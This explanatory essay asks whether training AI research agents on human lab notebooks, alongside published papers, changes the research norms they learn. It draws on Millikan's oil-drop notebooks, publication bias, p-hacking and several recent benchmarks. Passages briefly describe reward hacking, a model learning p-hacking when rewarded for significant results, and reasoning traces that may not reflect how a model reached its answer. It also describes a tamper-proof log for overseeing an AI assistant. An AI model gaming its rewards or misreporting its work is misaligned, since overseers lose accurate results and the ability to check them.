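# Training AI researchers on human lab notebooks: which research norms they learn

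## What does a lab notebook record that a published paper leaves out?

An AI researcher is an AI system that plans, runs, analyses or writes up research with some independence. These systems run on language models, which learn most of what they know about research from text people wrote. Finished papers are the easiest research text to get, but they mostly show what worked. Scientists also write a great deal while they work, most of which stays in the laboratory. These working records include failed runs, changed plans, doubts, and occasionally a shortcut the researcher would rather not explain in public.

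A model trained on papers and lab notebooks might learn different research norms and dispositions than one trained on papers alone. Research norms are standards of conduct in research, such as reporting every test that one ran. Dispositions are a model's tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations, whatever it says about itself. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training two matched models, one on each set of records, and comparing their conduct. The existing evidence comes from related questions, and reviewing it has to start with what papers and notebooks contain.

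A lab notebook is a dated record that a researcher keeps while research is under way, on paper or in software. It holds plans, settings, readings, rough calculations and remarks that something looks off. Process data is the wider term for records of how work was done, and it takes in drafts, logs, annotations and failed runs as well as notebooks. The date matters more than it may seem to. Whoever wrote Tuesday's entry did not yet know Wednesday's result, whereas researchers write the paper when they know how everything turned out. (Notebooks have large gaps of their own, so "everything that happened" would be too strong a description of them.)

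### Medawar's complaint

The immunologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar made the best-known attack on the form of the scientific paper in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), a talk for the BBC. His answer was yes, because he thought the standard layout misrepresents the thinking behind the work. He did not accuse scientists of misstating facts or drawing wrong conclusions.

Medawar had in mind the layout of biology papers of his day, which runs from introduction and previous work through methods and results to discussion. In the results section, the writer lists facts without comment, as if he had not been looking for them. He begins to consider whether they mean anything only in the discussion. Medawar traced this pretence to induction, the theory (he blamed John Stuart Mill) that scientists first observe without prejudice and that general truths then emerge from their observations.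 He thought the theory was hopeless because what people notice depends on what they have seen before, so nobody observes without prejudice. He also argued that Mill had treated finding an idea and testing it as one act when they are separate, and that observations cannot make a general law certain because the law covers more cases than were observed.

In Medawar's account, a scientist begins with a guess and uses it to decide which observations are relevant, which methods to use or drop, and which experiments to do. A reader who never learns of the guess sees the experiments without the reasons for them. Medawar wanted scientists to put a paper's discussion first and to stop being ashamed of where their hypotheses came from.

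He offered no data for any of this and admitted to some exaggeration. Many papers now do open with a hypothesis, but a reader usually cannot tell from the paper alone whether it came before or after the data. Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting an idea that the data suggested as if it were the prediction that the study set out to test. A dated notebook entry can show whether the hypothesis came first.

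### Millikan's oil drops

Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge is one of the few famous results for which historians can compare the published paper with the notebook behind it.

Millikan, a physicist at the University of Chicago, sprayed tiny oil drops between two metal plates and timed each one through a telescope as it fell under gravity and as an electric field pulled it back up. The two times give the drop's charge. Sometimes a drop catches an ion from the air and its charge jumps. If electricity comes in indivisible units, every charge and every jump should be a whole-number multiple of the same unit, *e*. The Viennese physicist Felix Ehrenhaft, who came to deny this, began reporting charges far smaller than the electron's in 1910. Millikan went back to the laboratory for better measurements, which he published in August 1913.

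Millikan's *Oil Drop Experiment Notebooks*, which the California Institute of Technology has put online in facsimile, cover that second campaign, from October 1911 to April 1912. The historian of physics Gerald Holton found about 140 identifiable runs in them, usually one drop to a page, and Millikan based the 1913 paper on 58 of those runs.

Millikan calculated the unit of charge in two ways for each run. If *t*<sub>g</sub> is the time of fall and *t*<sub>F</sub> is the time of rise, 1/*t*<sub>g</sub> + 1/*t*<sub>F</sub> is proportional to the drop's total charge, and the change in 1/*t*<sub>F</sub> from one rise to the next is proportional to the charge it has just caught. He divided each quantity by whatever whole number kept the answers steady, then compared the two. On one page from March 1912 they agree to about 0.1 percent, and in the corner he wrote "Beauty" and told himself to publish.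 This run became Drop No. 41 in the paper. For the next drop, the answers were about 1 percent apart, and he wrote "Error high will not use", adding that the run was probably all right and that he would work it up if he had time. On the following page he noted that he might omit the drop because of a discrepancy, but he crossed the note out and published it as Drop No. 39.

Millikan wrote in italics that the 58 drops were "not a selected group" and represented all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. In a later book he added that he had not left out a single one. The March pages refute the 60-day claim because the rejected run sits between two that he published, so it falls within the 60 days whenever they began. The 80-odd missing runs alone would not refute it, since the notebooks span about six months. Elsewhere in the paper, Millikan referred more narrowly to drops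 on which he had made a *complete* series of observations. A defender could argue that this wording excludes the rejected drop, since Millikan seems to have lost it early, but the italicized sentence covers every drop he experimented on in that period.

Millikan rejected some runs for reasons unrelated to the result, such as a drop in battery voltage, an air lock in the manometer or a faulty atomiser. He rejected others because of the result itself. In December 1911 a long run gave a value for *e* of 4.98 (in units of 10<sup>−10</sup> electrostatic units, as are the values below), well outside the error he expected, and he concluded that he could not have been watching an oil drop. Rejecting a run for this reason is a problem because the existence of one fixed unit of charge was the point in dispute. Holton himself showed how Ehrenhaft could have used the rejected March run. If charge comes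 in tenths of *e*, one may divide by 10.9, 12.9 and 13.9 where Millikan divided by 11, 13 and 14, and the two answers then match almost exactly.

Holton still defended Millikan's judgement. He argued that early in an investigation a scientist has to be able to put off accepting apparent refutations of a promising idea, and that counting every reading equally makes sense only once the apparatus has become routine. Ehrenhaft's group seems to have used all its readings, good and bad, and it found particles that almost no other laboratory could find. Holton also pointed to Millikan's next big project, in which Millikan expected Einstein's equation for the photoelectric effect to fail, worked on it for ten years, and reported that it held. This is good evidence that Millikan could give up a theory he liked, but it doesn't justify the sentence in italics.

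In *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results* (1998), the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin assumes that experimenters never use all their data, and asks whether their results depend on which data they use. He notes that Millikan was selective in his calculations as well as his oil drops, and had a clear expectation of what *e*, the electron's charge, should be. But later experimenters using other techniques and selection rules got the same value, which would be very unlikely if it were an artefact of Millikan's choices. Franklin also recomputed *e* from the original data, and the value barely changed, according to *Flirting with Fraud*, a history of science teaching page from the SHiPS Resource Center. The omissions affected the apparent spread of the measurements, which gave readers a false impression of their precision.

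That mattered in this dispute because Ehrenhaft had based his attack on scatter, recalculating Millikan's earlier data drop by drop to show how widely the charges varied. Millikan's value, 4.774 ± 0.009, is about 0.6 percent below the modern 4.803, a gap roughly three times the uncertainty he stated. The error came from a wrong figure for the viscosity of air, according to the American Physical Society's *August, 1913*, and choosing different drops would not have corrected it.

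Millikan could be open about selecting data when he had a rule he was willing to defend. Wilcox (2016), in *Robert A. Millikan meets the credibility revolution*, points out that the 1913 paper plainly states that he preferred drops with fall times between 10 and 40 seconds. Faster drops are hard to time by hand, and air currents and random molecular jostling disturb the slower ones. Wilcox adds that nobody knows why he chose those exact limits. This too is selection on a measured outcome, but nobody has made a scandal of it. Three years earlier, Millikan had been even more open, grading his observations with stars in print and mentioning that he had discarded one that came out 30 percent low. Ehrenhaft seized on the remark. A scientist might learn from this to keep such remarks in the notebook.

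Later writers have drawn opposite lessons from the same facts, and the notebook pages themselves contain neither. Segerstråle (1995), in *Good to the last drop?*, traces the retellings back to Holton's 1978 paper and finds that some present Millikan as a model of good scientific judgement and others present him as a case of misconduct.

### Results that never reach a paper

Millikan did publish a paper, but a null result, the finding that an expected effect or difference did not appear, often produces no paper at all. Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to write up and publish positive results more often than null ones. It is hard to measure because the unpublished studies don't appear in the literature.

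In 2014, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits avoided this problem by starting from a list of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, so they knew which experiments researchers had run, whether or not the results were written up. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that roughly two-thirds of the null results were never written up. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and 40 points more likely to publish them. Much of the loss therefore happens before any editor is involved, and for many null results the only written record may be in a researcher's notebook or on a hard drive.

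Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared standard psychology papers with Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the question and the plan before the researchers have results, and commits to publishing whatever they find. Among 152 standard papers, 96 percent reported a positive result, compared with 44 percent of 71 Registered Reports. Lee calls this a controlled test, which slightly overstates it, because researchers choose the format and may save it for their riskier hypotheses or for replications of findings they doubt. Still, those choices seem unlikely to explain the whole 52-point gap.

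Positive results are common outside psychology too. Lee also cites Daniele Fanelli's survey of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share reporting positive results passed 80 percent after 1999 and peaked at 88.6 percent in 2005. Machine learning, the field in which AI researchers do much of their work, has a version of the problem. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. They found claims to beat the standard numerical methods in 93 percent of the articles, and 79 percent of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak baseline.

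Chauhan tries to measure the distortion with a single number, the "null result gap". This is the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56, where 0.36 is the replication rate in a well-known project that repeated 100 studies. Chauhan concedes that the figure is rough. A failed replication does not prove the original finding false, and the 100 studies were not a sample of everything in print.

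Anyone who learns only from published studies is exposed to survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that passed a selection. Suppose every published synthesis of some compound used a dry solvent. A chemist reading those papers would conclude that dryness matters. But if the failed attempts also used dry solvent, dryness may not matter at all, and the chemist couldn't discover that by reading more published papers.

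Selection can also happen inside a single study. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches statistical significance as if it were the only one. The usual threshold is 5 percent: when there is no real effect, a test has a 5 percent chance of finding one anyway. Now suppose that a researcher runs 20 independent tests, with no real effect in any of them. Each has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

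P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at a 5 percent threshold and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, which usually lowers that chance, but it stays above 5 percent as long as the analyses differ at all. Someone who knows that 20 tests were run can divide the threshold by 20, to 0.25 percent, which brings the overall risk back to just under 5 percent. The notebook may record how many tests were run, but someone reading a paper that reports only one can't tell that a correction is needed.

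Franklin describes a case of the same thing in physics. In the 1980s and after, several groups reported signs of a new kind of particle in collisions between heavy atoms. To check, one group took half its data and tuned its selection rules until the signal was as large as possible. The resulting effect was five standard deviations, which chance alone should produce less than once in a million tries. When the group applied the same rules to the other half of the data, it found no effect.

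Researchers can guard against p-hacking and HARKing by preregistering a study, which means depositing a dated plan with the hypothesis and intended analysis before they see the data. This in effect publishes one page of the notebook and prevents later changes to it. The plan does not include later events, such as a failed calibration or the team's decision to drop a condition.

### How text shapes a model

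A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model. It assigns a probability *p* to each word or word fragment that actually comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the average of −log *p*, which makes the real continuation slightly more probable. This calculation has no term for good conduct, so the model learns whatever usually follows disappointing data in the training text, whether that is a new analysis and then a confident abstract or a plain report of failure.

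Later stages of training include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which could be notebooks. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may depend only on the result (outcome supervision) or on the steps of the work (process supervision). Both can lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the task as intended. If a model is rewarded for producing statistically significant findings, p-hacking is a form of reward hacking, and the model can learn it without having seen an example.

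Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before an answer. It resembles a notebook page, with false starts and second thoughts, but it may not faithfully record how the model reached its answer.

A model trained on a skewed sample of research might misjudge how often experiments succeed. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if it gives each of 100 planned experiments a 70 percent chance of working, about 70 should work. Publication bias gives some reason to expect a model's estimates to be too high, but this should be measured rather than assumed.

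A model can also know a norm without being disposed to follow it. The published literature contains many warnings against p-hacking, and a model that has read it can explain the practice, condemn it and do the calculation above. The same model may still p-hack when it has a messy dataset, a hypothesis that isn't working and a user who would like good news. Millikan is a human example. He left drops out but assured readers that he hadn't, so he probably knew that they would care.

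Notebooks could therefore teach a model both good and bad research norms. They are more candid than papers and also show more misconduct, often on the same page. When Millikan wrote "Error high will not use", he recorded the discrepancy honestly and decided in the same line not to publish it. A model trained to continue such pages might learn to write down its discrepancies, but it might just as easily learn to drop any run that has one. If its training text also included the 1913 paper, it could learn to record discrepancies in its notebook and omit them from its papers.

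## Which research records can models be trained on, and what is missing from them?

Laboratories produce far more process data than outsiders get to read. According to Decoding Bio's *Scaling Bio 009*, more than 1,300 biotech companies, including Merck, Moderna and Sanofi, use Benchling's electronic lab notebook. Those notebooks hold the customers' unpublished work, and training one model across all of them is "not on the table", although together they would make an enormous training set.

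Drug companies can still train models on their own archives. Eli Lilly trains models on its historic preclinical data, which it values at more than $1 billion. It lets biotech partners use the models free in return for their own data, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2026). Pfizer has agreed to let the AI company Boltz train models on proprietary data, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Archives like these presumably cover many compounds that never became drugs, which would make them less selective than the literature. But a table of measurements doesn't record why a chemist made one compound rather than another.

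University notebooks are harder to collect. Some scientists put theirs online, but Magas, in *Experimental Attempts in Electronic Lab Notebooks*, finds that public datasets of experimental attempts taken from notebooks are still scarce. The records are also spread across many programs. Higgins, Nogiwa-Valdez and Stevens (2021), in the data behind *Considerations for Implementing Electronic Laboratory Notebooks*, counted 172 current and historic ones. Scientists can also lose access to their records when the software changes. Mukhopadhyay, in *Electronic Lab Notebooks Are Failing Researchers. Could AI Tools Help?*, describes an immunologist who could no longer get to analysis results after another company bought the maker of his notebook and changed the system.

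Research done entirely on a computer leaves fuller records because the tools save them automatically. *Scientist World* (2026) provides about 6,400 hours of such records from AI models doing research. An average attempt lasted 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments, six revisions of the method and almost four revisions of the idea. The records include the logs and every saved version of the code. This is probably the most complete process data available, but a model trained on it would learn the habits of other models rather than those of human scientists.

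SimpleClosure, a company that winds up failed startups, helps them sell their emails and Slack archives to firms that build training tasks for AI. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure's chief executive told Forbes it had handled nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered over $1 million, or a little over $10,000 a deal.

### A dataset of attempts

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Magas proposes a kind of public dataset that doesn't yet exist. Each entry would describe a single experimental run, whether or not it worked. For example, someone could fill in the proposed fields for Millikan's rejected oil drop of March 1912.

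| Field | Millikan's rejected run |
|---|---|
| Goal | Measure the charge on one oil drop |
| Hypothesis, when available | Charge comes in whole-number multiples of *e* |
| Run text | The notebook page, word for word |
| Observations | Times of fall and rise; two values for the unit about 1 percent apart |
| Status | Unclear: "probably all right", but he would not use it |
| Deviation | He seems to have lost the drop early |
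| Response | Leave the run out; work it up later if there is time |
| Evidence spans for inferred labels | "Error high will not use", as grounds for the label "rejected" |

The last field, the evidence span, is the most useful safeguard. Scientists rarely write "status: failed", so a person or a model has to infer the label. The evidence span is the exact text that supports the inference, so anyone who doubts the label can check it. *Notes2Skills*, a method for turning lab notes into instructions for AI agents, addresses the related problem that notes mix firm observations with guesses.

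Training data made up of entries like this one would include what went wrong and what the scientist did about it, but not what else Millikan might have done with the drop, because the proposal does not list a field for alternatives.

### Real decisions as test questions

Three companies have already turned private records into tests of an AI researcher's judgement. None of the tests involved training a model on the records, so the results give some evidence of what the records are useful for, but don't show what a model would learn from them.

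Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data for AI, searched real drug discovery and genomics lab records for decisions that scientists had recorded. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes the 20 resulting tasks. (Edison Scientific's LABBench2 is a separate test.) In each task, the agent receives the records that existed at the time and must commit to a next step without seeing the lab's interpretation or choice. The benchmark scores each response on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the lab decided.

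In September 2026, five agents each tried every task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, and the weakest agent met 18.4 percent. These scores are uncertain because there were only 20 tasks, and the range for GPT-6 Astra is 34 to 48 percent. The agents were better at reading old experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47 percent of the criteria that involved identifying what something was, but 21 percent of those that required a choice, a commitment or a ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

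Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added to each task one sentence pointing to evidence the agent already had. With these additions, GPT-6 Astra got all five right. In one task, a compound that kills cells also set off an unusually strong early signal, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. The added sentence was an instruction to rank first the experiment that could distinguish causation from correlation, and the agent's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

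Gamow concludes that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it. That is plausible for the four agents that had already designed the test. But a one-sentence hint that states the deciding principle makes much of the decision for the agent, and Gamow ran each hinted task only once. It also didn't report trying a hint that pointed in an unhelpful direction, which would have shown how readily the agent follows any hint.

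The scores measure agreement with one laboratory's choices. Biologists checked every task, but if a lab made a merely adequate choice, an agent that proposed a better one would lose marks. Gamow also reworked any task that an AI solver passed trivially, so 41 percent is not an estimate of how often agents would choose well in ordinary laboratory work.

Benchling built a larger test from less informative records. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents 149 tasks based on differences between published protocols and the versions scientists adapted for their own experiments. These differences show exactly what a scientist changed, but someone else has to work out why. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 percent, and eight other models scored between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. The models did comparatively badly on tasks that depended on an expert's sense of the most likely or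 best approach.

Anthropic's selection of cases, by contrast, favoured the models. For *When AI builds itself*, the company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude, its AI model, on open-ended problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the session back before it got back on track. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, with access to how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

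Suppose a researcher and an equally good model each pick a sound next step 70 percent of the time, independently of each other. If we compare them only at moments when the researcher picked a poor step, the model's step is better 70 percent of the time and never worse, so the model looks far superior. If we compare them only at moments when the researcher picked a sound step, the model's step is never better.

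Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like, and it ran the second kind of test too. On 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic doesn't give the proportion of strong and weak moves in ordinary work, but the two figures allow a rough calculation. If a share *s* of moves are strong and the rest resemble the detours, the model wins

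0.64 × (1 − *s*) + 0.20 × *s*

of all comparisons. This is above one half only if *s* is below about 0.32. So unless Anthropic's researchers make strong moves less than a third of the time, the model would lose more often than it won. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments, although a Claude judge might also like the style of newer Claude models.

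The judge had another problem that choosing different cases would not fix. It had evidence of how the researcher's detour went wrong, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have gone wrong too.

### Working backwards from finished papers

Developers might try to generate records of how research was done, because real ones are hard to get. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent the thinking behind each of 1.8 million papers from the preprint server arXiv.

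Their program first strips out the references, acknowledgements and appendices. A generator model summarises each section, then writes a request that might have prompted the paper and a plan for the whole. Before each section it inserts a passage of deliberation about what the section should establish. The sections themselves stay word for word as published, and the abstract comes last. The generator's inputs for each passage are

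deliberation before section *i* ← title, full text of section *i*, summaries of all earlier and later sections

The result contains 57 to 60 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), about twice the 30 billion in the original papers.

Xu and colleagues further pretrained small models on either these expanded papers or the plain papers, mixed in the same amount of ordinary web text, and fine-tuned the models identically. The plain-paper model averaged 52.1 on four tests of writing. The expanded-paper models averaged between 53.5 and 54.3, depending on which generator had written the deliberation. This comparison of papers alone with papers plus an account of the work is similar in form to the experiment that nobody has run with notebooks. But the account is invented and concerns writing rather than laboratory work, and the tests did not cover honesty.

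Could such a method restore failures that a paper never mentioned? Imagine two laboratories. The first plans one experiment, and it works. The second tries 20 versions and publishes the one that worked, in a paper that happens to match the first lab's word for word. The generator receives the same input in both cases, so it has no way of writing about 19 failures for one lab and none for the other. Information theory has a general rule for this, the data processing inequality. Write *F* for the failures, *P* for the paper and *D* for the deliberation generated from it. Then

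I(*F*; *D*) ≤ I(*F*; *P*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The deliberation can't reveal more about the failures than the paper did. A generator also brings general knowledge from its own training, so it could guess at the failures such a project usually meets. Some guesses would be right, but nothing in the paper would show which, and the generator's idea of a usual failure comes largely from what people have chosen to write down.

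The generator also has a summary of the results when it writes the deliberation that comes before the methods, so its plans fit what the authors went on to find. Removing the appendices makes this worse, because authors sometimes use them to report variants that didn't work.

The expressions of doubt in the generated reasoning are also artificial. Xu and colleagues had generators of three sizes expand the same papers, then counted words such as "wait" and "maybe" in 10,000 of them. Per 10,000 words of reasoning, the middle-sized generator wrote "wait" 7.3 times and "maybe" 4.0 times, while the largest wrote them 2.0 and 1.0 times. The papers were the same, so the difference came from the generators. A model trained on this text could learn to sound unsure without learning when a scientist should be unsure.

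For a separate fine-tuning set, the generator was given the finished answer and told to write the thinking that supposedly led to it, without referring to the answer. The program discarded examples that contained a phrase such as "the provided answer". This is a reasonable way to make writing exercises, but as a model of research it looks a lot like HARKing, because the conclusion came first and the text hides that. It is unknown whether any such habit carries over to a model's research. Xu and colleagues, who aimed to improve writing rather than recover failures, say that the authors' real deliberation remains unknown.

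### The experiments nobody ran

When a lab considers five experiments and runs one, even a completely candid notebook can't record what the other four would have shown.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, in work on bail. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the statistician D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the same problem while consulting for a lender as a student. When the AI system recommended refusing a loan that a human officer had approved, the repayment records showed which of them was right. But when it recommended approving a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

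In a laboratory, it might work like this. Scientists consider 100 experiments and run 40, of which 24 succeed, a rate of 60 percent. A model would have run 50: 30 that the lab also ran, of which 20 succeeded, and 20 that the lab passed over. If all 20 of those would have failed, the model's success rate is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent. If all would have worked, it is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The notebook can't settle whether the model chooses better or worse than the lab. D'Amour shows that the width of this uncertainty grows in proportion to

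Pr(the human declines and the AI would go ahead)

so the records are least informative about a model exactly where it would do something new.

The neglected experiments might not have gone like similar ones that the lab did run, because people also act on things they never record, which D'Amour calls "intangibles". For example, a chemist may have skipped an experiment because the starting material looked slightly off that morning. Comparing several decision-makers helps somewhat. D'Amour explains that data from a randomised trial of two human-run systems can narrow the range of possible results for an AI system working alone, but can't reduce it to a single value. *Scientist World* has an advantage here because several AI researchers attempt the same problem and each attempt has a measured result.

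A model trained on a record of choices can also learn one laboratory's circumstances as if they were good practice. Air Street Press' *AI needs science’s search history*, an essay from an investor in AI companies, gives the example of a lab that never uses cryo-electron microscopy (imaging frozen molecules with electrons to work out their structure) because it doesn't own the microscope.

Suppose the notebooks cover 200 decisions, and cryo-electron microscopy would have been the best next step in 60 of them. The lab used it only three times, on a borrowed machine. A model trained to predict the next entry does best by matching the frequencies in its training data, so it gives the technique a probability of 3/200, or 1.5 percent. The right figure for a well-equipped lab would be 30 percent. Ten times as many notebooks from the same lab would leave the estimate at 1.5 percent. Adding 200 decisions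 from a lab that owns a microscope and uses it 60 times raises the estimate to 63/400, about 16 percent, which is wrong for both labs. The model needs data on which lab has the microscope, but scientists who never had the option of using one have little reason to record that they lacked it.

Singhal writes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that to build its test, Benchling had to learn, among other things, how to separate idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning. Expert reviewers can do some of this afterwards with protocols, but they would find it much harder with an option that was never written down.

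### Failures without reasons

Records of failed syntheses have helped a model predict successful ones, but "failed" is a poor label by itself because it doesn't show whether the reagent had degraded, the measurement was too insensitive to detect anything, or the idea was wrong.

How much a null result shows depends on the test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose an effect has a 50 percent chance of being real, and the test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the test would detect a real effect 90 percent of the time, a null result lowers the chance that the effect is real to about 10 percent. If the test would detect it only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 42 percent, so the scientist has learned very little. A model can't tell these two results apart if the notebook entries describe both with the same word. Published null results are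 often no clearer. Air Street Press cites a review of 234 negative studies in five leading medical journals, which found that only 30 percent of the studies discussed statistical power.

Much of the missing explanation was only spoken. Air Street Press reports that Alasdair Russell, who leads a genome-editing group at Cambridge, has started recording his group's conversations and messages as a branching graph. A branch divides when a meeting produces two plausible experiments and goes dark when people quietly stop pursuing one. In *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works*, Reinhardt proposes a $2 billion programme of laboratories that would record everything from body-camera video to keystrokes. He gives the example of a published recipe for growing carbon nanotubes, which may specify 800°C and a nickel catalyst but omit that the reactor needs three hours to reach an even temperature.

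That fact would fit in one line of a notebook. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge that is harder to record, drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's argument that some practical knowledge cannot be put into words. An experienced researcher may see that a curve has the wrong shape but be unable to say how. If Polanyi was right, better note-taking will recover the three hours but not the ability to recognize a wrong curve. Video might capture what the researcher was looking at, but a model would still have to learn what the researcher noticed.

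### Dating the decision before the result

People also rewrite their notes. The textbook publisher eCampusOntario advises students to buy notebooks with numbered pages and a stitched binding, so that nobody can remove a page without leaving evidence. Electronic notebooks need some equivalent. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for an AI research assistant. The assistant can add entries to its notebook but not erase them, and the surrounding software separately logs what the assistant does in a file that the assistant has no tool to change. Readers can then compare what the assistant wrote with what it did. The log doesn't yet capture the software environment in which an analysis ran.

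These measures protect an entry once it is made, but a scientist can still wait until Friday and write up the week as if it had gone to plan. Air Street Press warns that scoring people on their decision logs would encourage this, and says that ten minutes of honest logging per decision is worth more than an hour of writing for show.

The essay proposes six things that a usable decision record should contain:

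1. the evidence available at the time, and nothing that arrived later;
2. the options considered, including those dismissed in a sentence;
3. for each option, the expected result, the scientist's confidence in it, and the cost in time and money;
4. the choice, with the reason for it;
5. what happened;
6. how the result changed the scientist's mind.

The second and third items are the main additions to Magas's fields, and they provide a place to record "no microscope". If three scientists disagreed, the record should keep all three opinions, since an average would hide the disagreement. A Registered Report also fixes a plan before the results, but it doesn't preserve the rejected options.

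The scientist must date the first four items before the result comes in, because later edits to them can make a model trained on the notebook overconfident. If she gives each of ten similar experiments a 60 percent chance of working, and six work, she is well calibrated. Suppose she later tidies the notebook, changing her confidence to 90 percent for the six that worked and 20 percent for the four that didn't. The new numbers make her look more perceptive, but nothing in the earlier evidence distinguished the six from the four. A model trained on the tidied entries would learn to write "90 percent" six times in ten and "20 percent" the other four, more or less at random. On new experiments of the same kind, only about 60 percent of its "90 percent" predictions would come true.

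Even honestly dated records lack results for the options researchers didn't choose. Air Street Press suggests that labs sometimes run their second choice, with funders setting aside a small part of a grant to pay for it. These occasions would best be chosen at random, because if scientists ran their second choice only when they already doubted the first, the results would again come from a selected set of cases.

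The essay also proposes giving models either papers alone or papers plus decision histories, then asking them to rank experiments on unfamiliar projects. The scores would cover calibration, the information gained for the money and time spent, and how quickly a model gives up on weak ideas. This would test scientific taste and, through calibration, one part of honesty. To test research norms more fully, the same models would also have to run the experiments and write them up, so that someone could count how many of the failures they reported.

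## Do models trained on published papers inherit the bias towards positive results?

Current large language models learn from published science and a great deal of other text, then go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A habit that looks like publication bias could come from any of these stages. Researchers have measured several such habits, most directly by testing what models predict when given an open scientific question.

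### How often models predict no effect

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, used 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, all posted after 2023. They left out arXiv because its full text is a standard part of training data, so a model might have reproduced the preprint authors' hypotheses instead of generating its own. OpenAI's model o3-mini extracted the hypotheses from each preprint and, separately, a description of the background and the puzzle. They discarded any description containing a sentence too similar to one of the hypotheses. Then 26 language models each proposed hypotheses from the descriptions, as many as the preprint authors had.

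In one example, the puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over six months affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human authors predicted that changing the mix would make no difference, because partisan hostility rests on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility. OpenAI's o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

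Bao and colleagues call the human prediction a substantive null hypothesis, meaning that the researcher expects no effect. In contrast, researchers usually hope to reject the kind of null hypothesis found in a statistics textbook. If the team running a drug trial expects the drug to work, "no difference in 30-day mortality" isn't a substantive null.

To find substantive nulls automatically, the team had o3-mini write 1,000 null and 1,000 non-null hypotheses and trained four standard text classifiers on them. The classifiers used word frequencies, including those of words such as "no" and "not" that such classifiers often drop. The team counted a hypothesis as null if the average of the four classifiers' probabilities that it was null was above one half. This method correctly classified 99.5 percent of held-out examples.

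That accuracy would be too low for something this rare, because if 8 papers in 1,000 contain a null, an error rate of 0.5 percent adds about 5 mistakes. False alarms must be much rarer than that, at least on text that models wrote, because the classifier flagged only 1 in 10,000 responses from some models. It might also miss nulls that a model words unusually. That is less likely for o3-mini, whose phrasing the classifier had learned, and o3-mini was one of the models with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

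Human authors proposed a substantive null hypothesis in 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so less often. The rates in the table come from a random sample of 10,000 papers, in which the human rate was slightly above 0.8 percent.

| Source | Responses with at least one null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 1.03% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20% |
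| GPT-4.1 | 0.06% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.05% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% |
| o1 | 0.01% |

Giving the models the paper's introduction and related work made little difference. The gap also appeared in 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint and were probably too recent for any of the models to have seen. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, none of the models did. The best single model, Ministral 3B, proposed one in only 1.85 percent of all such cases.

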